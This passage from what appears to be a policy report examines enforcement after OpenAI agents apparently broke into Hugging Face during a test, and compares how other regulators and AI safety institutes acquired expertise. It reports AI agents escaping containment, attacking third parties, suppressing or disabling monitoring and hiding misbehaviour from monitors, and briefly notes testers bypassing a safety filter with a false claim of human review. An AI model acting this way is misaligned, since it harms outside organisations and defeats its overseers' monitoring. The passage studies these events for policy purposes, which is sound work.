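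These exclusions would matter a great deal in an enforcement case, because an authority would need to know whether OpenAI's managers had enough warning to prevent the break-in. The first messages between agents, which OpenAI traced to May, the June alarm and the compromise of 5 July all fall outside METR's dates. Greenblatt says the team didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and was not asked to confirm its claims. OpenAI did engage outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. But OpenAI's report describes CrowdStrike as assisting the company's lawyers, so OpenAI may be able to keep some of that work confidential in court.

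Soon after OpenAI's announcement, METR had argued that companies should log such incidents systematically and that independent researchers should investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's investigation, The Decoder reported. That would have helped here only if the researchers could also choose which period to examine and which questions to ask.

### Police, state attorneys and Congress

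Very little is known about any criminal investigation. The FBI declined to comment to Reuters, which could not establish whether the bureau had formally opened one. The public record shows no charges over the break-in.

A lack of expertise is one possible explanation, but a more obvious one is legal. The main American hacking offence requires someone to access a computer intentionally without permission, and OpenAI describes its agents' actions as unintended. Prosecutors would probably need evidence that people at the company knew what was happening and let it continue. Ordinary investigators are used to gathering such evidence, which would come from internal messages and the staff on duty. This is only a guess, since the FBI has not explained its reasons.

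State attorneys general acted more visibly. By 4 August, 15 of them, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, had told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). This took almost no technical skill. It was a sensible first step because logs can disappear quickly and OpenAI was rebuilding the systems that its agents had compromised. OpenAI says it preserved the storage of one such system when taking it offline on 5 July, but outsiders don't know how complete the company's records are.

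One of the coalition's announcements was technically careless. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's office wrote in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model in July. The agents had actually escaped during an internal test, and OpenAI says it never intended to release the main model. A press officer may have chosen the wrong word, but investigators have to get this distinction right because some AI laws treat a model on the market differently from one in a laboratory.

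Alabama went further and issued a subpoena, which its attorney general announced on 24 August in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). According to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*, the office was examining whether OpenAI's controls and oversight had broken state consumer protection law. That law lets Alabama demand records, but it doesn't fit the case well, because the direct victim was another technology company and the agents were not a product consumers had bought. The state would have an easier case if OpenAI had made false promises to its customers about safety.

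In September Congress joined in. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry and called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). Members of a Senate subcommittee also wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Law360, *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*). Senators can draw attention to a problem and may write a better law, but they can't fine a company for breaking an existing law.

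### The European Commission's questions

The break-in happened about three weeks before the European Commission gained its powers over AI developers on 2 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier story that OpenAI had notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act. In July, however, the Commission couldn't yet threaten developers with a fine if they didn't answer its questions.

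The Commission's formal questions about the incident were almost certainly separate from the first requests of 24 August, which went to many developers and dealt with their general practices. Those requests did overlap with the incident in subject matter. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that the Commission's Henna Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel on 9 October that one question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

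On the same day, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic in particular, after several attacks by AI systems that had got out of control. The Commission included Anthropic because one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to the Euronews report that Constantin relays, both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, and the AI Office sent its requests after judging these documents insufficient.

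This sequence suggests that the office had enough experts to act, since someone there had read the documents and seen that they left important questions open. More than two months passed between the start of the Commission's powers and the first reports of these requests. A larger staff might have reached that view sooner, but the office may also have spent that time waiting for the companies' documents or working out whether the law applied.

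Uuk recounts that by late November the Commission had gone on to ask how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Judging the answer about monitoring takes an engineer, though a lawyer can compare the other answers with public reports.

Constantin reports that some lawyers think the AI Act doesn't cover the incident because of its research exemption. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. OpenAI's description of the main model as internal and "not intended for release" fits this exemption well. But in July, according to Fortune, the company had called it a "pre-release model", which suggests a later launch. The Commission could use its powers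 to request the plans and emails that would show which description was accurate.

The Commission could point out that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and that the agents were acting on another company's live systems. However, the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and this was an accident. A better argument may be that developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce systemic risks that stem from development as well as from use. OpenAI had also introduced GPT-5.6 Sol in June. If that model was already on the EU market when its agents joined the attack, the exemption would be harder to claim for what those agents did. And a company that notified the EU under the Act may find it awkward to argue that the Act doesn't apply, though it could say it gave notice out of caution.

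More engineers could establish relevant facts, such as what each model did, but they wouldn't settle this dispute. The attack also ended before the Commission could impose fines, so OpenAI may argue that any penalty should cover only what it did from August onwards. If the Commission opens a formal investigation, its lawyers will probably have to deal with both legal questions before anyone argues about the quality of OpenAI's safeguards.

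### California's lawsuit

California relied on much older law. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta alleges the company misled the public about safety and that its conduct is a public nuisance, in this case a danger to the public and to critical infrastructure. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Such an order could cost the company far more than the $1 million per violation allowed under the state's frontier AI law.

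The choice of law avoids the problem the Commission faces. Bonta argues that OpenAI developed and tested its models "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public", as quoted in AFP's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If testing endangered the public, it shouldn't matter much whether OpenAI meant to sell the model. But public nuisance is broad, and a judge will have to decide how it applies to an AI laboratory.

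Bonta alleges that OpenAI's models ignore instructions, cheat, hide their misbehaviour from monitors and attack other companies. At least two of the supporting facts come from OpenAI's own publications. The company reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. California therefore didn't need its own laboratory to make these claims.

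The state may also have had information that the public hasn't seen. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which retells a Politico story, reports that Bonta's office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". It adds that OpenAI had accepted binding security commitments in 2025, when Bonta cleared its restructuring. OpenAI says that it has shared information with his office. Bonta still complains that the true extent of OpenAI's violations is unknown because the company is not transparent, so his complaint is about access to records rather than a shortage of engineers.

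OpenAI disputes the suit. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the published reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that depart from instructions. OpenAI had also said there was no merit to an earlier private suit that sought a court order to stop its agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

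Pusateri's point about other laboratories has some merit. Anthropic's model also broke into outside organisations, and METR has documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving across the major companies. California may have chosen OpenAI because its incident was the worst, or because OpenAI had published so much about it. If companies conclude that what they publish will be used against them in lawsuits, they may publish less next time. Authorities would then depend more on powers to compel disclosure, and on people who can tell when a company's answer is incomplete.

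Expertise is likely to matter more as the case goes on. According to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026), Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security. OpenAI's report partly supports his case. In it, the company concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a quicker response, and that its new monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI can reply that the attack was the first of its kind and that its agents exploited unknown flaws. To answer that, the state will need engineers who can explain to a judge what a competent developer would have done on 5 July.

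## How have regulators of other technical industries acquired expertise?

Regulators of other industries have long needed engineers who could earn far more at companies. Europe's data protection authorities asked their governments for bigger budgets. The EU's platform regulators and America's drug regulator charged fees to the companies they oversee. America's nuclear regulator stationed inspectors inside power plants, while its aviation regulator let manufacturers' employees do much of the checking. More money and staff often made these regulators faster, but there is much less evidence that the added resources made them stricter.

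### Data protection authorities

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed how companies in Europe use personal data since May 2018. National authorities enforce it, and fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. *5 years GDPR crisis* (2023), a report by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, puts the authorities' combined budget at about €327 million in 2022. That was double the 2016 figure, according to Agence Europe's *GDPR poorly enforced against Big Tech, says Irish association*.

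Few of the staff this money paid for were engineers. ITPro's *Understaffed data regulators putting GDPR at risk of collapse* reported in 2020 that Germany's authorities had 101 technical specialists, or 29% of Europe's total, which implies about 350 across the continent. Spain had 36 and France 28. The UK's authority was the largest, with some 680 employees, but only 22 (about 3%) were technical specialists.

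Between 2018 and 2023, European data protection authorities imposed a fine in 1.3% of their cases, according to noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025). The rate ranged from 6.84% in Slovakia to 0.03% in the Netherlands. It is a poor measure of strictness, because many complaints are unfounded or end when the company gives way. Ireland, where most of the big American technology companies have their European headquarters, fined companies in only 0.26% of cases, yet its fines averaged €476 million a year, about two-thirds of the European total.

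The Dutch authority's budget grew by 62% in four years without a significant increase in fines. noyb, a campaign group that brings privacy cases against companies, concludes that the authorities lack political will. It has an interest in that conclusion, but other evidence supports it. ITPro's *Irish data regulator fails to resolve 98% of big tech GDPR cases* reports that the Irish authority proposed fining WhatsApp no more than €50 million, and raised this to €225 million after other European regulators intervened. By late 2022, according to the Irish council's report, the other authorities had outvoted Ireland in 75% of its decisions in EU-wide cases, each time to demand tougher action.

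Delays in simple cases, such as disputes over cookie banners that anyone can check, are also hard to blame on a shortage of engineers. In *Austrian data protection authority slammed by CJEU*, noyb complains that decisions in Austria often take three years or more, even in cookie banner disputes, against a legal limit of six months. The authority says it needs a bigger budget, and it may well need more lawyers and clerks.

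Data protection authorities may still lack expertise for the hardest cases, such as working out what a company's advertising software does with personal data. The budget figures don't show how much of the new money went to engineers. The authorities can also borrow outside specialists from a pool run by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which covers subjects including cryptology, mobile apps, behavioural advertising and AI (EDPB, 2026). This suits an authority that needs a cryptologist for only a month every two years.

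### Platforms that pay for their own supervision

Very large platforms and search engines pay the European Commission to supervise them under the Digital Services Act. The annual fee depends on how many users a service has and whether the company made a profit, and it cannot exceed 0.05% of the company's worldwide net income. Total fees rose from €45 million for 2024 to €58.2 million for 2025, according to PYMNTS's *A Drop in the Bucket* (2025). The AI Act created no such fee for AI developers.

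*EU Commission ramping up digital platform enforcement* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the European Commission's platform enforcement team had some 81 staff in 2024 and wanted 60 more. The Commission's report on the *overall annual costs incurred for the fulfilment of the Commission's tasks* (2026) shows that it recruited 80 people in 2025, but later in the year than planned. That year, the equivalent of about 138 full-time staff supervised the platforms, nearly twice as many as the AI Office had in its two enforcement units in summer 2026. Two-thirds of the platform staff were on contracts rather than being permanent officials or temporary agents.

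The late hiring was one reason the Commission left €15.7 million of the fee unspent, more than a quarter of what it had planned to spend. A fee avoids disputes over funding, but the Commission still had to recruit people. It bought some help from other public bodies, including €5 million of expertise from the EU's intellectual property office and €1 million from its own centre for studying algorithms. For 2027 it plans to have 270 full-time staff on this work, according to the European Commission's *Overview of elements accounted for the estimation* (2026).

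The first fines came as the team was growing:

| Company | Case opened | Latest result | Months from opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | December 2023 | €120 million fine, December 2025 | 24 |
| AliExpress | March 2024 | €550 million fine, July 2026 | 28 |
| Temu | October 2024 | €200 million fine, May 2026 | 19 |
| Meta, over scam advertisements | April 2024 | Preliminary findings, December 2026 | 31, and not finished |

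The extra staff probably helped, but cases that take about two years would have started to finish around then anyway. Some of the evidence also didn't require engineers, such as the test purchases of unsafe products that the Commission partly relied on in the Temu case. The work continues after a fine. The Commission accepted Temu's plan to correct its failures only in October 2026, and gave it four months to carry the plan out (EconoTimes, *EU Gives Temu Four Months to Carry Out Digital Services Act Plan*, 2026).

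The fee doesn't seem to have made the Commission reluctant to punish the companies that pay it. The main problem with the fee has been lawsuits. Meta and TikTok challenged how the Commission calculated their fees, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions because the Commission had used the wrong type of legal act, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025). The court left the fees in force while the Commission corrected the error. Every company paid on time, but eleven cases about the fee were pending at the end of March 2026, and fighting them takes lawyers' time.

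Meta also complained that loss-making companies pay nothing, however much work they cause (Techzine, *X and Amazon pay approximately no supervisory fee for European DSA*). Snapchat's owner confirmed in 2023 that it would pay nothing (BNN Bloomberg, 2023). A profit-based fee on AI developers would likewise exempt any that lost money, even those with enormous sales.

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine. Its search function, which has 159.1 million users, must now undergo risk assessments and independent audits (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). The DSA team and the AI Office will therefore both supervise OpenAI, and could reasonably share engineers.

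Political pressure is a bigger threat to independence than the fee. The Commission enforces these rules while negotiating with the American government, which has attacked them as censorship. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, recommended in March 2026 that an independent agency take over enforcement of the DSA, though it thought this might not yet suit the AI Act. Kai Zenner and Maria Koomen want a single agency for all the EU's main digital laws. Euronews' *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (2026) quotes Koomen's estimate that more than 300 bodies now share the work, many without enough staff or expertise. Merging them would reduce the number of engineers needed, but it would take years and would not by itself make regulators willing to confront companies.

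### Drug reviewers paid by drug companies

American drug regulation is the longest-running test of industry fees. In the 1980s, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often took more than two years to review a new drug, and both companies and AIDS patients wanted it to move faster. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge companies for each application. In return, the agency promised to decide on most standard applications within 12 months, later 10, and urgent ones within six.

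The US Government Accountability Office found in 2002 that the number of Food and Drug Administration staff reviewing new drugs had risen by 77% in eight years. The median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. This is strong evidence that a shortage of reviewers had been slowing the agency down. However, review deadlines were introduced at the same time as the extra funding, and they probably account for part of the improvement.

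The law's effect on safety is disputed. The accountability office found that 3.5% of the drugs approved in the eight years after the law were later withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with 3.1% in the eight years before, a difference too small to prove much. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn or to need serious warnings later. FDA staff disputed the data. The same year, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated that faster approvals had saved at least 140,000 years of life and that unsafe drugs had caused the loss of at most 56,000.

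The fees also changed which work the FDA did. For the first ten years it could not spend them on monitoring drugs already on sale, and it cut back other activities to meet the law's conditions on reviewing. In 2004 Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx, which millions of people had taken, because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Congress later gave the FDA more money and stronger powers to oversee approved drugs. A fee on AI developers that paid only for tests before release would create the same imbalance.

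Fees now pay for roughly two-thirds of the agency's work on human drugs. A company pays for the review whether or not the agency approves its drug, so no single rejection costs the agency money. Critics still worry that depending on fees will lead the agency to try to please companies, especially since it negotiates new performance targets with the industry every five years. The industry's influence is more likely to show in those targets than in individual decisions. The targets are mostly about speed, because companies care about it.

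Drug companies accepted the fees because they can't sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, and each month of delay costs them sales. AI developers in Europe don't have to wait for approval, so they gain nothing from a faster or better-staffed AI Office. Lawmakers would probably have to impose a fee against the developers' wishes.

### Inspectors who work at the plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing inspectors inside power plants as a trial in 1974, and extended this to every operating plant after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Resident inspectors watch maintenance and tests, read the operator's records of faults, respond to accidents and hear workers' allegations, according to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Program*. Each plant has at least two, so the country needs more than a hundred.

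The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) pays resident inspectors on a special scale, with extra money for those who relocate or stay. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, pays engineers and policy officers on the same scale. Some NRC inspectors come from the navy's nuclear programme or from industry, and others come straight from college. The NRC trains all of them extensively. It recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it licenses, which shows that a regulator can both charge industry fees and keep inspectors on site.

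The inspectors' effect on safety is hard to measure because serious accidents are rare and plants improved for many other reasons. Inspectors can miss serious damage. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid over a period of years, while resident inspectors were at the plant. The NRC's inspector general found that the agency had let the reactor run several weeks longer than its staff first wanted, largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown. Officials at headquarters made that decision, so capture can also affect regulators who don't work alongside the company's staff.

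An inspector who works beside the same people for years may come to trust them too much. Regulators usually address this by moving inspectors regularly, but they lose some of the inspectors' knowledge of the site. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has recently put more weight on keeping that knowledge. In June 2026 it extended the time inspectors can stay at a nuclear fuel facility from seven years to ten, and added guidance on staying objective (NRC, 2026).

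In March 2026 the agency also approved changes that cut routine inspection hours by 38% while keeping two inspectors at each plant (NRC, 2026). It argues that plants perform better than in 2000 and that some inspections found very little. But an inspection may find little because the plant is safe, because the inspection is poor, or because the presence of inspectors makes operators behave well. Findings will also be a worse measure of plant performance in future, because the agency is changing which minor problems it records.

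The same reforms affect the mock attacks that test a plant's guards, which the NRC has run since 1991. After 2028, plant operators will run the exercises and NRC staff will watch, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) objects that this ends an independent test, and links it to the Trump administration's interference with the agency. An executive order did call for the wider reforms. A regulator can lose capacity through politics even when it has trained staff and secure funding.

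### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Aircraft makers employ far more engineers than any regulator, so the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has for decades let some of those engineers check designs on its behalf. Under a system the FAA adopted in 2005, the manufacturer selects and manages these employees, and the agency oversees the manufacturer. By the time of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, while the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 people, according to the House transportation committee's final report in 2020.

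Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development, and the FAA's engineers never fully understood the change. In 2019, a review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

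Boeing had also withheld unfavourable evidence from the FAA. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds, and the House committee found that the company never told the FAA about the test. The hypothetical AI developer similarly hid its 55% figure. In a 2016 survey of Boeing's delegated employees, 39% said they had felt undue pressure, so some of the people best placed to object had reason to keep quiet.

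Before the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA no longer knew enough to choose which parts of an aircraft to check itself. Its engineers had delegated review of MCAS to Boeing partly because an early and much weaker version looked routine. Delegation alone didn't cause the crashes, since American airlines had built up an extraordinary safety record under the same system. The FAA also could never have hired enough people to check every part of every aircraft. But delegating the interesting work makes it harder for a regulator to recruit and train people who could take that work back.

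In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the manufacturers' employees to whom it delegates work, and required manufacturers to disclose more about critical systems. In January 2024, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not replaced four bolts. The FAA then sent more inspectors into Boeing's factories and capped production of the aircraft at 38 a month. It could act without first winning a long case because Boeing needs its approval to build and sell aircraft.

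### How frontier AI compares

Few companies develop frontier AI, so the nuclear approach would probably need few inspectors. Two resident inspectors at each of six developers would be 12 people, fewer than the 18 evaluators in the hypothetical 40-person unit. A resident at OpenAI might have seen the alarm on 27 June, before the agents reached the internet, though someone would still have needed the authority to stop the test. The small number of companies also makes capture more likely, because an inspector who wants a better-paid job in the field would have only a handful of possible employers. A ban on joining the inspected company for a year or two would help, but it would deter some good candidates.

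The companies have enough revenue to pay a fee. The FDA charges more than $4 million to review a new drug application that includes clinical data. The same fee on 12 frontier models a year would raise more than $48 million, over five times the cost of the hypothetical unit. Lawmakers should probably base the fee on revenue or computing power instead of profit, and set the formula in law so that regulators don't have to negotiate it with the companies they inspect. With so few companies paying, one developer could provide a large share of the regulator's income. A reserve fund or a guarantee from the public budget would make it easier for the regulator to order that developer off the market.

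Fast product change is a much bigger difficulty. When the Commission fined AliExpress after 28 months, the shopping site was still running and could be fixed. An AI developer would have replaced its model several times by then, so an order would have to cover how the company tests and protects all its models rather than one model. Inspectors on site could follow these changes better than a team that requests documents after each release. They would need up-to-date engineering skills, though, and an engineer who spends ten years inspecting may fall behind. Short postings, followed by a period of research or testing elsewhere, seem to fit AI better than the NRC's long ones.

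AI has no settled safety standard, which weakens all these approaches, especially delegation. FDA reviewers can ask for controlled trials, and nuclear inspectors can compare a plant with its licence. The FAA expects a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. No comparable figure exists for the chance that an AI model helps someone build a weapon or escapes from a test. When Boeing's employees checked a design for the FAA, they at least had a published requirement to check it against. AI developers who checked their own models for a regulator would also be deciding what counts as safe, and officials who had never run such tests would have little basis to disagree.

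## What can government AI safety institutes do, and what can they not?

Some governments already have AI safety institutes whose staff run such tests. These institutes usually can't compel companies to do anything, and they get access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements.

The agreements can give testers broad access. By March 2026, according to NIST, three frontier developers were letting its testers use their models before and after release, and had waived the terms of service that forbid attacks on the models' safeguards. The testers share their results with the developers in confidence.

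If the invented developer had signed such an agreement, a good institute might have found the 55% before the model went on sale. It could have told the developer privately, warned a minister or, if the agreement allowed, published the figure. It couldn't have made the developer correct its report.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government founded its institute in November 2023 and gave it unusual resources for a team of civil servants. The AI Security Institute, or AISI, gets £66 million a year and priority access to public computing programmes worth over £1.5 billion. It recruited 23 researchers in about four months that winter and now has more than 100 technical staff.

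Pay explains some of this growth. AISI adds an allowance for technical skills to the normal civil-service salary, so its engineers earn much more than its policy officers. But even its best-paid technical roles pay far less than the leading AI companies do. They also pay less than the top of the ordinary American civil-service scale in Washington, which was $195,200 in 2025 according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank.

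A government can build a strong team without matching industry salaries if the work is attractive. Recruits to AISI test unreleased models alongside well-known researchers. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Staff can also expect someone powerful to read their results. The chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and the interim director, Adam Beaumont, was chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

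The AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes much of what it finds. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 frontier systems, and other publications cover single models. *Updates on AISI's work* includes a September 2026 test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such attacks reach victims through software they trust. Although the attacks were simulated, an official in Brussels or California could still use the result to decide what to ask OpenAI.

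After AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview in April, Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from the institute, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). AISI gives away its testing software, Inspect, so a regulator with only a few engineers doesn't have to build its own from scratch.

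### What the tests have changed

The clearest cases come from developers. In September 2025 OpenAI said that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI fixed some of these weaknesses in its software, and responded to others by changing how it enforced its policies or retraining the filters that detect dangerous requests.

Anthropic reported the same month that British and American government testers had bypassed an early version of its filters by falsely claiming that a human had reviewed the conversation. Another of their attacks disguised harmful exchanges so well that Anthropic redesigned the safeguard instead of fixing a single flaw. OpenAI also credited NIST's testers with finding two new vulnerabilities, CyberScoop reported, which could have let an attacker take over ChatGPT's agent while it worked for a user. OpenAI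 fixed them within one business day.

Developers continued to include AISI's findings in their documents in 2026. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that AISI found.

In all these cases the developer had its own reasons to act. It received free help from experts, and the repair cost it little. Delaying a launch costs far more, and there is little evidence that institutes can get a developer to do it. The UK government says that AISI's work helps companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions", but no developer is known to have withheld a model because of AISI's findings. A company may have done so quietly. The public record suggests that institutes are good at improving safeguards that a developer already wants to improve, but it contains no case of an institute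 changing the mind of a developer that disagreed.

### When the testers cause an incident

An institute also has to run dangerous tests safely. In 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people and organisations, according to its *Incident Report*. The institute had given the agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters to see how useful the models might be to an attacker.

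Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* reported that AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The worst of these was an agent's attempt to slip harmful code into software that volunteers develop in public. AISI knew of no real-world harm but called it a serious security incident.

AISI had some warning. In April it described how an agent it had confined to a test environment worked out the institute's name and who one of the human operators was. After the later incident, AISI changed its security and published a study of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. That was a decent response, but AISI was largely investigating itself, as OpenAI did after the break-in at Hugging Face.

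The incident strengthens the case for separating testing from regulation. A body that did both would find it hard to fine OpenAI for poor containment in the same year that its own AI agents attacked third parties.

### The American centre and its budget

The American AI safety institute, which the Biden administration created in 2023, is part of NIST, a Commerce Department agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, and shifted its focus towards national security and foreign models. According to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Lutnick described it as a place that could tell people whether a model was safe, and added, "And we're not going to regulate it."

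Some accounts put CAISI's 2026 budget at $10 million and others at $15 million, because only the higher figure includes a loan. Congress appropriated $10 million for 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. According to IFP, CAISI also had a $10 million loan from a federal fund for modernising technology, spread over 2025 and 2026, which adds $5 million for 2026.

Almost everyone who has looked at this budget thinks it is too small. At a House hearing in July 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said that CAISI would need close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed that it needed more resources but didn't name a figure.

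| Amount per year | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $10 million | Congress's appropriation for CAISI in 2026 |
| $15 million | CAISI's full budget for 2026, with half of the loan |
| $20 million | The amount in Obernolte's bill |
| $26 million | IFP's estimate for a minimal CAISI |
| $27 million | The president's request for 2027 |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate for a CAISI that could do everything the administration has asked of it |
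| About $88 million | AISI's £66 million |
| Close to $100 million | Obernolte's estimate of what CAISI needs |

Transformer reports that AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff. CAISI's $15 million budget gives a rough idea of its size. IFP puts the full cost of one technical employee, including overheads, at about $350,000 a year, so the budget would pay for some 40 people and a little computing. The invented unit of 40 people would cost almost the same, at $14.7 million including $700,000 for computing. But that unit spent all its time testing a dozen new models and their updates, while CAISI also writes guidelines, tracks competition with China and helps other agencies buy AI.

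CAISI's many duties also account for most of the difference between $15 million and $84 million. IFP estimates about $14 million for monitoring AI and running evaluations, and $25 million for developing new tests and standards. Those figures leave out support staff, contractors and computing, but a body that only had to check developers' claims would clearly need much less than $84 million. Testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one, so IFP's comparison with Britain isn't very useful. It calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million to match Britain's effort as a share of government spending.

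CAISI would still have a hiring problem if it had more money. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* attributes this to pay caps, slow recruitment and rules that make new officials sell their investments. A researcher who holds shares in an AI company could lose far more by having to sell them than by taking a lower salary. The think tank, which is close to the Trump administration, wants Congress to create a special route for hiring AI experts. Kratsios suggested that experts could come for a "tour of duty" and then return to industry.

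### What CAISI tests

CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models show that a small government team can check a developer's claims. Z.ai, a company in Beijing, said that its GLM-5.2 model was roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reported that the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private programming test that CAISI had built. It also judged GLM-5.2's overall ability similar to that of a model OpenAI had released six months earlier.

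GLM-5.2 is an open model, so CAISI's testers could download it and run it on rented servers without asking Z.ai for anything. They compared it with versions of American models that had their outer layer of safeguards switched off. Ordinary customers can't use those versions, so CAISI depends on American companies even when it tests a Chinese model.

The centre can also work fast. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* appeared a week later. The model completed the simulated network The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best American models. The two institutes ran only a few of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

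CAISI can also draw on expertise from the rest of the government. The taskforce it chairs had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. But CAISI lacks a very secure place to run the most dangerous models. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged "CAISI+" with its own high-security computing.

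### Nobody has to listen

CAISI has good testers, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI. But as Transformer points out, the law doesn't require anyone in the federal government or at the AI companies to listen to them.

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, his former employer. In May the Commerce Department deleted a web page about CAISI's agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. The administration then used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before. According to Transformer, CAISI's results made little difference because the outcome depended on a struggle among senior officials, advisers and business leaders.

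An executive order of 2 June gave some of the most sensitive testing to other agencies. According to the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), the order requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The order also has them decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered", and the NSA's director decides when to share an assessment with developers and researchers.

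There are good reasons for this arrangement. The NSA knows far more about real cyberattacks than a standards agency does, and publishing a detailed account of what a model can break into could help criminals. But a state attorney general or a European official cannot use a secret assessment to check a company's public claims.

The same month, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of frontier models. Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, asked the administration to reverse the decision. CAISI published assessments of three Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 later. The GLM-5.2 assessment included scores for American models, but only as a comparison. Either the administration dropped its order or the order never covered foreign models, and the public evidence fits both explanations.

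### The bills in Congress

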